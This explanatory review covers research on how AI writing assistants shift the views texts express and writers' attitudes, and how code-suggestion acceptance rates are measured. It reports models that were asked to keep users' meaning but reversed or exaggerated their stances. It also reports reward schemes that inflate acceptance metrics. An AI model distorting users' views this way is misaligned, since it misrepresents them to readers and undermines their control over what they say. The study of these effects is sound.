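Random assignment solves part of this problem. People assigned the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and those assigned the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections and about friends and family. Because the assignment was random, these differences show that the assistants changed the topics of the finished posts.

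It is less certain that the suggestions changed what people typed for themselves. Someone who accepts half a sentence about bullying will probably finish it on the same subject, and the second half then counts as their own text. A better test would look only at people who accepted no suggestions, about a quarter of those with an assistant, and compare the topics they chose across the different assistants. The logs are public, but Bhat and colleagues don't report that comparison.

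### Why writers felt in control

Participants said they were in charge because they could reject, edit or delete anything. P2 admitted having "deviated from my original neutral stance" but was comfortable with that because they could always take a sentence back. When asked whether the AI had influenced them, P7 said no, "Because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions."

They did have this control over each sentence, but not over which ideas the assistant suggested. P15 judged the points about fake news, mental health and harassment one at a time and found each one true. That kind of check catches false statements but not a one-sided selection, because a post can lean heavily to one side even when its writer believes every sentence. To notice the slant, P15 would have had to search their memory for what was missing, and the suggestions kept interrupting that search.

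Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting, the finding in media research that news coverage influences which issues people consider important, even when it doesn't determine their opinions on them. The comparison fits P15 well and shows why it is hard to say whether the assistant displaced P15's judgment. P15 had considered and endorsed every reason in the post, but the model's suggestions had determined which reasons P15 considered.

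P1 read the suggestions in full until about the fourth sentence, then began to trust the assistant and pressed tab to accept them without reading to the end, even though P1 could still reject any of them.

### Five explanations for the change in attitudes

The topics of a post are part of the view its writer expresses. In both the 2023 and 2026 experiments, surveys after the writing also showed a change in the attitudes people held, and that change needs a further explanation. Williams-Ceci lists three possible explanations. People may also have learned something new or deferred to an apparent expert. These five explanations lead to different predictions.

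| Explanation | What changes the writer's attitude | If she accepts no text | If she feels she had no choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information | She learns arguments she didn't know | She can still shift | She can still shift |
| Deference | She trusts a source that seems expert | She can still shift | She can still shift |
| Self-perception | She infers her opinion from what she has written | She shifts only if she makes the point in her own words | She doesn't shift |
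| Cognitive dissonance | She relieves the discomfort of having written against her opinion | She shifts only if she makes the point in her own words | She shifts little or not at all |
| Biased scanning | One side's arguments come to mind more easily | She can still shift | She can still shift |

The suggestions contained little new information, which would have been the least worrying explanation for the shift. P16 "wouldn't have thought of" misinformation or hate speech without the assistant, but this sounds like being reminded of something familiar. P15 said the suggested problems were ones "we know are real issues". New information also can't explain why the suggestions in the 2026 work had more influence than a list of the same arguments.

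Jakesch and colleagues also argue that if people were gradually being convinced, their posts should have moved further toward the assistant's side as they wrote. Instead, the posts leaned that way from the first sentence, and by a similar amount throughout. Like the control group's posts, they began with favourable points and ended critically. But this is weak evidence about attitudes, because a first sentence can lean toward the assistant just because the writer accepted some of its suggested text, whatever she comes to believe later.

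Some evidence supports deference. In the 2023 experiment, 84% of participants whose assistant agreed with them said it was knowledgeable. P1 thought the vocabulary and sentence structure sounded like those of someone who had researched the subject, and said "that's why I kinda started believing in it". Fluent prose is a poor reason to believe a claim, since a language model can write equally well for either side. But participants rated the assistant's expertise after writing with it, so some may have rated it highly because they had come to agree with it. The warnings in the 2026 experiment failed, which also counts against deference.

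*An Attitude Strength and Self-Perception Framework* gives two conditions for psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory to apply. The person's inner sense of the attitude must be weak, and the behaviour must be freely chosen. Writing with inline suggestions seems to meet both, at least when few people have entrenched views on the question.

Under the theory, the feeling of control would also matter more. *Optimizing the ingredients for imagery-based interpretation bias modification for depressed mood* describes a study in which people rated holiday destinations before and after making a blind choice, which their preferences couldn't have guided. Their ratings changed only when they believed they had made the choice themselves, not when a computer had made it. If writing works the same way, a writer who feels in charge is more likely to treat a sentence she accepted as a sign of what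 she thinks. But she also knows a computer wrote it, and the holiday study doesn't show which of these matters more.

The interviews offer less support for cognitive dissonance as an explanation. Dissonance requires people to write something they disagree with, but most participants accepted suggestions because they agreed with them or at least saw nothing wrong with them. P5, who disagreed and was annoyed, argued against the assistant. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the shift in the 2026 work was also consistent across participants of all political leanings. If that includes people who already shared the assistant's view, dissonance can't explain their shift.

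### A test of dissonance in 39 laboratories

Psychologists were studying how writing changes attitudes long before AI assistants existed, usually by asking students to argue for a policy they opposed. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such experiment, with 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most laboratories, the policy was an increase in tuition fees. The researchers told one group to write arguments for the policy, asked a second group to do the same while reminding them that they could refuse, and asked a third group to write arguments about other policies.

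Dissonance theory predicts that the second group will change most, because people who wrote freely can't blame the instructions. Vaidis and colleagues found no difference between the first two groups (d = −0.03, interval −0.10 to 0.04). But students who had freely written in favour of the policy favoured it more afterwards than those who had written about something else (d = 0.26). They also reported more discomfort. However, those who felt most uncomfortable favoured the policy least afterwards, so discomfort doesn't appear to have driven the change.

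Critics replied that the students who had only received instructions still rated their freedom to refuse at about the middle of the scale, so both groups might have felt responsible for what they wrote. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that nine earlier studies reported even higher ratings in the same kind of group, yet researchers still read those results as support for the theory. They agree that one failed replication doesn't disprove the theory. But the older evidence is weak, because in about a hundred earlier experiments of this type, the average group had only 17 people and none of the researchers preregistered their plans.

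The result is also hard to explain with self-perception theory, which likewise predicts that free choice matters. The critics could use their reply to defend both theories equally well.

The students' attitudes shifted by about as much as those of people who used a slanted assistant (d of about 0.2). The students had up to five minutes to write at most three arguments, about as long as people spent on the forum post. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, since the students had to argue one side and the forum writers could say what they liked. Still, a few minutes of arguing one side in writing can apparently shift attitudes this much without any AI.

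Biased scanning fits these results with the fewest adjustments. Writing arguments for higher fees brings those arguments to mind whether or not the student could have refused, and the effect doesn't require discomfort. Biased scanning also explains why P1 thought less about the pros and why the warnings failed. It is consistent with the shift Science News reports among people who accepted no suggestions, but new information or deference could explain that shift equally well.

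The case for biased scanning rests mostly on ruling out other explanations, because none of these studies measured which arguments people had in mind when they answered the attitude question. The light-bulb experiments on defaults came close by asking people to list their thoughts before choosing. Researchers could ask writers to do the same just before the survey, then check whether the assistant's points come first and whether that order accounts for the shift. Writers like P5, who spend the session arguing against the suggestions, would provide another test. They have the opposing arguments fresh in mind, so if biased scanning is the main cause, they should end up further from the assistant's view than they began.

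## How AI rewriting changes the views a text expresses

The assistants in the 2023 and 2026 experiments favored one side because researchers had instructed them to. Most people use assistants that nobody has deliberately slanted, often on text they have already written. Suppose the forum writer drafts her own post and then clicks a button marked "improve". She has already decided what she thinks and wants only better wording, but the rewritten post can still express a slightly different view.

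### Nine models told to keep the meaning

LinkedIn offered a button like this for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models from five families handle such requests. Eight were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and one was proprietary.

In the improving task, a model received a real Twitter post on one of six topics, such as feminism or atheism, and a request to improve it, polish it or make it more engaging. In the drafting task, the model turned a one-sentence argument from the web on one of eight topics, such as gun control or nuclear energy, into a post. Every request included an instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

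The researchers measured opinion using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar texts getting similar numbers. For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of human posts labelled "in favour" and, separately, those labelled "against". They scored new texts from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by how close they were to each average, combining five classifiers built on different embedding models. They measured the effect of an edit as the change in score, so an edit that took a post from 0.60 to 0.70 moved it by 0.10. A model has a directional bias if its edits consistently shift texts toward one side when it was asked to keep their meaning unchanged.

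Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, showed a directional bias on all six Twitter topics, moving posts against atheism and in favour of the other five. The other models mostly moved posts the same way. The summary *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions that models favoured, and atheism and the death penalty among those they pushed against.

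The main analysis left out edits that moved a post's stance score across 0.5, because few users would post them. Such reversals were common on some topics. When Gemma 3 12B improved posts against feminism, 61% were then scored as in favour of it, while fewer than 1% of favourable posts were then scored as against it. For gpt-5.6-luna, the proprietary model, the figures were 19% and 1%. In one example, someone mocked climate warnings with "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING" and a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A small Ministral model missed the sarcasm, added a reference to "new research" and changed the hashtag to one calling for climate action.

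Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked each model to write a statement on each topic. Models that wrote more favourably about a topic tended to edit posts in its favour, with a correlation of 0.41. A model's stated opinions therefore account for only about a sixth of the variation in its editing bias (0.41² ≈ 0.17). On atheism, the models wrote favourable statements but edited posts against it. Asking a chatbot for its opinions is therefore a poor way to predict how it will edit.

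### How far to trust the scores

On human texts with known labels, the combined classifiers picked the correct side about 87% of the time for Twitter posts and 90% for web arguments, but only 82% for feminism. The researchers sampled only posts that the classifiers had scored correctly, so some apparent reversals are probably classifier errors on the edited versions. But random errors would produce reversals in both directions, so they can't explain a rate of 61% in one direction and under 1% in the other.

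A systematic mistake would be harder to spot. Models tend to write in an upbeat tone, and a classifier might score cheerfulness as support. Gemma 3 12B moved posts in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which is suspicious because it isn't a coherent political slant. Some scores also reflect vocabulary more than argument. One person joked about being scared of becoming a vicar because people kept asking about it. The classifiers scored this post as fairly strongly against atheism (0.23), and the edited version, which asked for prayers, as even more strongly against it (0.06). The edit did make the post more religious, but neither version mentions atheism.

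In a further test, the researchers added political viewpoints to the models' instructions. As the viewpoint became more conservative, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed, so the scores respond to real changes in slant. The direction of the bias is fairly certain on topics such as feminism, where the gap is large, but the exact sizes are less certain until people have read and judged the edited posts.

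### Essays that turned neutral

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, chat access to GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to use however they liked. Of these, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves and 27 had the model generate much of it. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher in relative terms among these heavy users than among people who had no AI, an increase that would turn a 20% share into about 34%.

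The heavy users chose to rely on the assistant, so the figure can't be read as the assistant's effect. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been most willing to let it write the essay. The 28 lighter users produced essays much like the control group's, which fits both self-selection and an effect of the assistant. GPT-4o labeled the essays' stances, and its error rate is unknown. The heavy users reported that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else.

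A second part of the study avoids self-selection. It uses 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had received comments from an expert and revised the essay by hand. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three commercial models and compared the models' revisions with the students'. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, and tended to make the essays more supportive of self-driving cars.

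The models changed the views a text expressed even when asked only to correct grammar, and this finding drew the most attention. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". After Claude Haiku, an Anthropic model, edited the grammar, the reason became "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edit dropped "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so the conclusion no longer followed from the reason.

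Such errors do occur, but the average grammar edit was much milder. In the headline comparison, the models also received the expert's comments, many of which were about claims and evidence and so conflicted with the instruction to edit grammar. Without the comments, grammar edits shifted the essays about a third as far (0.013 instead of 0.042 for gpt-5-mini on one measure). The "minimal edits" condition is also misnamed, because its prompt, "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", invites a complete rewrite.

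*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is more reassuring about whether rewriting preserves meaning. Three models polished thousands of human texts, and 87% of the similarity scores between original and rewrite were above 0.95, where 1 is identical. But these scores also come from embeddings, which mostly reflect what a text is about. The two sentences about perks and drawbacks share nearly all their content but make opposite claims. Because high similarity can hide a reversed claim and low similarity may reflect only a change of style, neither result shows how often polishing changes what a text argues.

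Abdulhai and colleagues also studied peer review, where the conclusion has consequences. They compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference, each with one review by a person and one that detection software attributed to AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, the AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43 and the human reviews 4.13. (The paper's abstract describes the gap as a full point, which these averages don't support.) The AI reviews also commented less on clarity and more on reproducibility. Both groups reviewed the same papers, so differences between papers can't explain the gap, but reviewers who hand their work to a model may differ from those who don't.

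### Writers who approved the result

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used people instead of classifiers in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on three political proposals each. For each one, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a paragraph based on the participant's rating, reasons or full text. Participants had to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then choose whether they would use it or their own to explain their view to someone.

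Writers changed the AI paragraph in only 23% of cases, usually very slightly, and preferred it to their own in 63%. Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing AI was involved. The researchers left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own version, since those AI paragraphs would probably never circulate.

The same writers seemed more politically extreme when they used AI, by 4.5 points out of 100, and more confident, by 7.8. They also seemed better informed, more optimistic and less angry, and readers guessed that they were richer and better educated. These changes were about half as large when the model had the full paragraph to work from as when it had only the rating or the list of reasons.

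This result may differ from the essays that turned neutral because the models had different information about the user's view. A model that receives a rating of 80 and a request for an opinion paragraph writes a strong argument for the view that rating indicates, and can exaggerate it. Someone who asks a chatbot about money and happiness without stating a view is likely to get a neutral, balanced answer.

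### What approval shows

The writers read the paragraphs and accepted them, and more than half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better than their own attempt. They could have been right. Many people think more clearly than they write, and hesitant writing might lead a reader to underestimate how strongly they feel. In that case, the AI version would convey their views more accurately than their own.

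Röttger and colleagues checked this by comparing readers' impressions with what writers had reported about themselves. AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. The writers also said they disliked some of the changes in principle. On average, they rated the acceptability of AI making their political opinions seem more extreme at 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer.

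People may approve text that distorts their views because they accept a range of paragraphs, not only those that match their opinion exactly. Someone who rates their agreement at 70 could approve a cautious version or a forceful one without feeling misrepresented. If the model consistently writes the forceful version, each writer can sincerely approve it and the group will still look more extreme than it is. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed had a similarly low threshold for agreeing.

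These writers had also committed to a rating, a list of reasons and a full paragraph before they saw the AI version. This thorough form of cognitive forcing didn't keep the published view close to the original. It may still have protected the writers' own attitudes, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that. The stakes were also low, and people writing to colleagues or voters under their own names might edit more.

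Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme made no detectable difference. In a follow-up with 669 people, those who saw such a notice edited and preferred the AI text about as often as those who didn't. Instructing the models to preserve the writer's position didn't clearly help either. Exaggeration fell by 55% when the models generated several paragraphs and a separately trained model selected the one it predicted would come closest to the writer's position. However, the share of writers who preferred the AI text also fell, from 59% to 49%. The selected paragraphs sounded less confident and less clear, so people seem to like the more forceful text partly for the same qualities that make it misleading.

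### Suggestions that pull style toward one culture

An assistant can also change what people say about themselves. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote alone and others had inline suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The researchers didn't tell the model to favour any culture. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

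With AI suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Comparing each group's assisted writing with the other group's unassisted writing showed that Indians using AI moved toward the Americans' natural style (d = 0.22) more than Americans using AI moved toward the Indians' (d = 0.12). A program trained to tell the two groups apart was right 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. On the emails alone, which don't mention dishes or festivals that could identify the writer's group, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%.

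Better grammar doesn't explain this, because the suggestions reduced errors by about the same amount in both groups. People who wrote alone about Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while those with suggestions wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and warmth, which would suit almost any festival. Similarly, biryani "in Malabar style", with raita and lemon pickle, appeared in writing done alone, while writing done with suggestions mentioned "rich flavors and spices".

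The suggestions had less effect on the choice of subject. Sushi was the favourite food in three Indian essays written with AI and in none written without it, while Christmas was the subject of 3 of 24 essays without AI and 5 of 36 with it. The similarity result is also less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treats thousands of pairs of essays as separate observations although they come from only 118 people.

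Similar changes appear when people ask a model to polish finished text. Sourati and colleagues found that polishing reduced the variation in writing complexity across texts by 21% to 50% in most of their comparisons. Programs that predict an author's traits from their writing also became less accurate, and their errors were skewed toward certain traits. For instance, they labelled more authors as Democrats, including some Republicans. Outside the laboratory, variation in Reddit stories, local news and research abstracts has declined since ChatGPT appeared, though the decline in abstracts began earlier.

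Whether AI rewriting leads to a single style depends partly on whether everyone uses the same model. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) shows mathematically that if people keep adapting to one shared model, their styles converge, to a degree that depends on how much weight each person gives to their own preferred style. Models that adapt to individual users can preserve differences. The paper also shows why people might converge more than is good for them as a group, since a writer gains from sounding clear and conventional, but the loss of their distinctive voice harms others. These results come from equations and simulations, and nobody has yet tested them on real writers.

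### How a small edit could move a population

A shift of a few points in one post hardly matters. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked what happens when one model edits the posts through which people influence each other. They adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard description of how opinions spread in which people balance the views around them against the view they started with. In its simplest form, each person's opinion x changes at each step according to

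x(t+1) = λx(0) + (1 − λ) × (average of neighbours' edited opinions).

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how stubborn people are, meaning the weight they keep on their starting opinion x(0). The edit is

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν,

where ν is the opinion that the AI pulls toward and m is how much of the original opinion survives. With m = 1 the AI changes nothing.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, λ = 0.2, m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. One edit turns a post of 0.5 into 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, a shift of 0.03. Readers see posts at 0.53 and move to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524. They then write posts that express 0.524, which the AI edits to about 0.552, and their readers move to about 0.541. Opinion stops moving when a further round leaves it unchanged:

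x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.08), which gives x ≈ 0.586.

The total shift is 0.086, almost three times the effect of a single edit. Without the AI, everyone would have stayed at 0.5.

Stubbornness drives this result more than anything else. Keeping the other numbers fixed and changing only λ gives the following.

| Weight on starting opinion (λ) | Where opinion settles | Total shift compared with one edit |
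|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.642 | 4.7 times |
| 0.2 | 0.586 | 2.9 times |
| 0.5 | 0.527 | 0.9 times |
| 0.8 | 0.507 | 0.2 times |

With this edit, the network amplifies the bias only if λ is below about 0.47. In the advice experiments described earlier, people moved an average of a third to a half of the way toward an adviser's estimate. If they responded to posts similarly, λ would be above 0.5 and the network would dampen the bias. The comparison is loose because those people got one piece of advice, while social media users see posts from the same neighbours repeatedly. Still, a λ of 0.2 assumes very impressionable readers.

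The example also assumes that the AI edits every post. If it edited only three in ten, spread evenly, opinion would settle near 0.532. The example further assumes that readers take each edited post as the author's real view and that no news or outside argument affects their opinions. Competing assistants with opposite slants would partly cancel each other's effects. However, the equations understate the shift in one way, because an edited post changes only its readers' opinions, whereas the experiments with slanted suggestions found that writers' own attitudes moved as well.

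There is some evidence that AI edits to a post can also change its readers' opinions. In another follow-up, Röttger and colleagues measured people's agreement with political proposals before and after they read a paragraph. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the same writers' own paragraphs. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer most, and close to zero where it had changed them least.

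Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, with invented opinions and stubbornness, and edits estimated from Gemma 3 12B's behaviour. Average opinion on abortion started out opposed and stayed there when nobody used AI, but became more favourable as the share of users with AI rose. With 60% of users relying on it, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit. That figure comes from the most extreme of many combinations of settings, and the ratio can be large simply because a single edit had very little effect. The more dependable finding is that average opinion moved in the direction of the AI's bias, most of all when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

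### One line in X's prompt

The same equations apply to features that change what people read instead of what they write. On X, users can click "Explain this post" to get background on somebody else's post from Grok, the platform's AI model. X has published the instructions it sends to Grok, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could recreate the feature. They had Grok explain 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, five times each, with three factual claims per explanation. Another model, gpt-5.4, then sorted the 1,170 claims by the side they supported.

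Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. Most of its claims about pro-life posts were supportive, and 4% were opposed. After adjusting for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% interval 9 to 38).

They then removed X's four content guidelines one at a time. Only one clearly increased the tilt, an instruction to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" while remaining objective. It accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, and the tilt that remained without it was too small to distinguish from chance. The instruction doesn't mention abortion, and nothing in the audit shows that X intended this effect.

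The posts were all from 2016 and covered a single subject, so the audit can't show how Grok treats current posts or other issues. But the model and its access to search were the same throughout. A user who presses the button sees three short factual claims and can't tell from them that a different sentence in the instructions would have produced a different selection.

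## Acceptance rates for suggested code and text

Experiments with slanted assistants involve a few thousand people doing one short task, while the companies that make assistants have records of millions of people doing everyday work. The companies publish mostly acceptance rates from those records. Most of these rates are for code, where bad suggestions are easier to catch than in an essay because the programmer can run the result.

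### From a pause to a log entry

When a programmer paused while typing, the 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, sent part of her file to a language model and showed the model's continuation in grey at her cursor. Gmail's Smart Compose offers to finish sentences in much the same way. Cursor, a newer code editor, doesn't wait for a pause. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, its Tab model makes a prediction whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day.

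Most opportunities to make a suggestion end without one being shown. The model may respond too late, after the programmer has typed something else, or the suggestion may fall below a display threshold, the minimum score it needs to appear. Jackson and colleagues describe how Parth Thakkar worked out Copilot's threshold in 2022. A small formula calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was under 15%. Jackson and colleagues' best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) describes a similar filter, called Circuit Breaker, at another company.

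The software also needs a rule for how much to suggest. Google's first system for its own engineers generated one line at a time and used additional thresholds to determine whether to continue to the next (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022, *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*).

Pressing tab accepts the suggestion, and typing anything else rejects it. The log records the time, the code sent to the model, the suggestion and whether the user accepted it, but not whether they read it. Google counts a rejection only if the suggestion was visible for at least 750 milliseconds, so suggestions that appear only briefly during fast typing don't lower the rate.

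*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) reports figures for each of these steps from 2,047 Copilot users over four weeks in early 2022. The average user had 13,085 opportunities for a suggestion, saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504. Ten minutes after acceptance, 241 were still unchanged. The 27% acceptance rate often quoted from this study is only the share of displayed suggestions that users accepted (504 of 1,872).

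### Three ways to count the model's contribution

The acceptance rate for suggestions has to be distinguished from the share of the final code that came from the model and from the share of accepted code that survives later editing. A programmer who accepts only one suggestion in ten may still get most of her code from the model if that suggestion is an entire function. Another programmer who accepts nine in ten writes nearly everything herself if the accepted suggestions are all closing brackets.

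Google has published the first two measures several times, most recently in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026). The 2024 row of the table comes from *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024).

| Period | Acceptance rate | Characters per accepted suggestion | Model's share of new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, single lines | 25% | 21 | 2.6% |
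| 2022, several lines | 34% | 73 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 37% | not given | 50%, ignoring pasted text |
| March 2025 | 45% | 62 | 70.6% ignoring pasted text, 28.7% including it |

The figures for 2022 and 2024 are out of date, and even the latest ones are more than a year and a half old, but they show that the measures can grow at very different rates. The acceptance rate for single lines less than doubled in three years, while the model's share of new code grew about ninefold, even by the lower of the two counts for 2025.

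Those two counts cover the same four weeks of work. Together they imply that of every 100 characters entering Google's code, engineers accepted about 29 from the model, typed 12 and pasted 59. The model's share is therefore about 71% if pasted text is excluded and 29% if it is included. Both are fair readings of the logs, so anyone quoting either figure should say whether it includes pasted text.

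The best public data on whether accepted suggestions survive still come from Ziegler and colleagues. Averaged over users, 46% of accepted suggestions were unchanged after ten minutes, and 76% were unchanged or had only limited edits. GitHub's *The road to better completions* now reports that a newer Copilot model had a 12% higher acceptance rate than an earlier model and produced 20% more characters that users accepted and kept, but these relative figures don't give the absolute level of either measure.

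Figures from other companies are mostly lower than Google's. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a rate of about one-third for Copilot at ZoomInfo, a business data company. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), from Meta, cites rates of 21% and 22% from earlier work on code completion. For email, Google said in 2016 that Smart Reply, which offers short ready-made answers, had helped with 10% of the replies people sent from its Inbox app on phones. The 10% is a share of all replies, including those to messages for which Smart Reply had offered nothing, so it can't be compared with the rates for code.

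### One model, three thresholds

A company can raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions, without improving its model. For example, a model might have a suggestion ready at 1,000 different moments. The user has a 60% chance of accepting each of 200 suggestions, a 30% chance of accepting each of another 300 and a 10% chance of accepting each of the other 500. The software can show all of them, the 500 most likely to be accepted or only the top 200.

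| Suggestions shown | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 260 | 740 | 26% | 160 seconds |
| 500 | 210 | 290 | 42% | 1,360 seconds |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 1,120 seconds |

Every row uses the same model. With the strictest threshold, the acceptance rate more than doubles, but users accept fewer than half as many suggestions in total.

The last column uses a formula from Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*. They reason that a suggestion is worth showing only if the chance of acceptance is higher than

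A code suggestion saves time on average only if the programmer is likely enough to accept it. The minimum probability is the time spent waiting for the suggestion and checking it, divided by the time saved by accepting it. The time saved is the time to write the code by hand minus the time to edit the accepted suggestion. This assumes that a programmer who rejects the suggestion then writes the code by hand.

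Suppose a suggestion appears instantly and takes 4 seconds to check. Writing the code by hand would take 20 seconds, and editing an accepted suggestion takes 4. Suggestions then break even at an acceptance rate of 4 / (20 − 4), or 25%. Each suggestion shown takes 4 seconds to check and each acceptance saves 16, so the middle setting saves the most time, although the strictest has the highest acceptance rate. If checking were slower or the pieces of code shorter, the strictest setting could save the most. The formula counts only time, so it leaves out the harm from mistakes that the programmer accepts and never notices.

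Mozannar and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on past records from 535 Copilot users at Microsoft. In the data set aside for testing, users had accepted 22.5% of the suggestions they saw. The filter could have hidden 52.9% of all suggestions, and users had rejected 91.3% of the hidden ones. The researchers calculate that the acceptance rate would have risen to 45.6%, but they expect this figure is an overestimate.

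Part of the overestimate comes from an arithmetic error. Out of 1,000 suggestions, users accepted 225. The filter hides 529, including about 46 that users had accepted, which leaves 179 acceptances among 471 suggestions, or 38%. The published calculation removes 4.6% of the acceptances (about 10) instead of 46. Even at 38%, the filter would have raised the rate by more than two-thirds without any change to the model, but hidden a fifth of the suggestions users had accepted.

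Tests on live products show the same trade-off. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports randomised comparisons in which a filter improved the acceptance rate but reduced the share of code that came from completions. The two measures can also rise together. When Google began reusing recent predictions to show suggestions faster, users saw more suggestions, the acceptance rate rose by 17%, and the model's share of new code rose by 41%, according to Tabachnyk and colleagues.

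### Training a model on the tab key

Cursor's developers trained the Tab model to make no suggestion when one was unlikely to succeed. They preferred this to a separate filter that would hide bad suggestions after the model had produced them. The training used reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model so that it earns more of a numerical reward.

In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

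0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward learns to make suggestions only above that threshold. Different reward values would change the threshold. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion. Each round of training needs users' reactions to the current model, so Cursor released new versions throughout the day and took one and a half to two hours to collect the data for the next step.

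The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both changes are relative to the old model, the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. For example, if the old rate was 25%, 250 acceptances from 1,000 suggestions would become about 253 from 790. Users would get about as much from the model as before, with roughly 200 fewer unwanted suggestions. This is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than readers might infer if they took the 28% increase as a measure of the model's ability.

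Training a model on acceptance can also bias it toward short suggestions. If each line of a five-line function independently has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants, the whole function has only a 59% chance. Suggesting one line at a time would then get a higher acceptance rate, even if the programmer would prefer the whole function.

Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict whether programmers would accept a suggestion, then had it score correct solutions to 164 short programming problems, cut off at different lengths. When at least the first line of the solution was already in place, the highest-scoring fragment ended within the first fifth of the remaining solution in over 60 problems, and in at least 40 it was just the first token, a word or piece of a word. Some of this preference for short fragments may reflect the model's training data, which came only from Copilot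 and tended to contain short suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues had already warned that cutting suggestions in half and offering the halves one after the other would probably raise the acceptance rate without helping anyone. Cursor's adjustment for size may reduce the problem, though Jackson and colleagues don't say how large the adjustment is.

The model also gets the same reward whether a programmer checks a suggestion carefully before accepting it or presses tab without looking, and adjusting for size doesn't fix this.

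### Accepting first and checking later

Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion before they have made up their minds about it. For *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 programmers solving a set task with Copilot. Immediately afterwards, each programmer watched the recording and labelled what they had been doing between each logged event and the next, choosing from 12 activities such as writing new code, looking up documentation or waiting for a suggestion.

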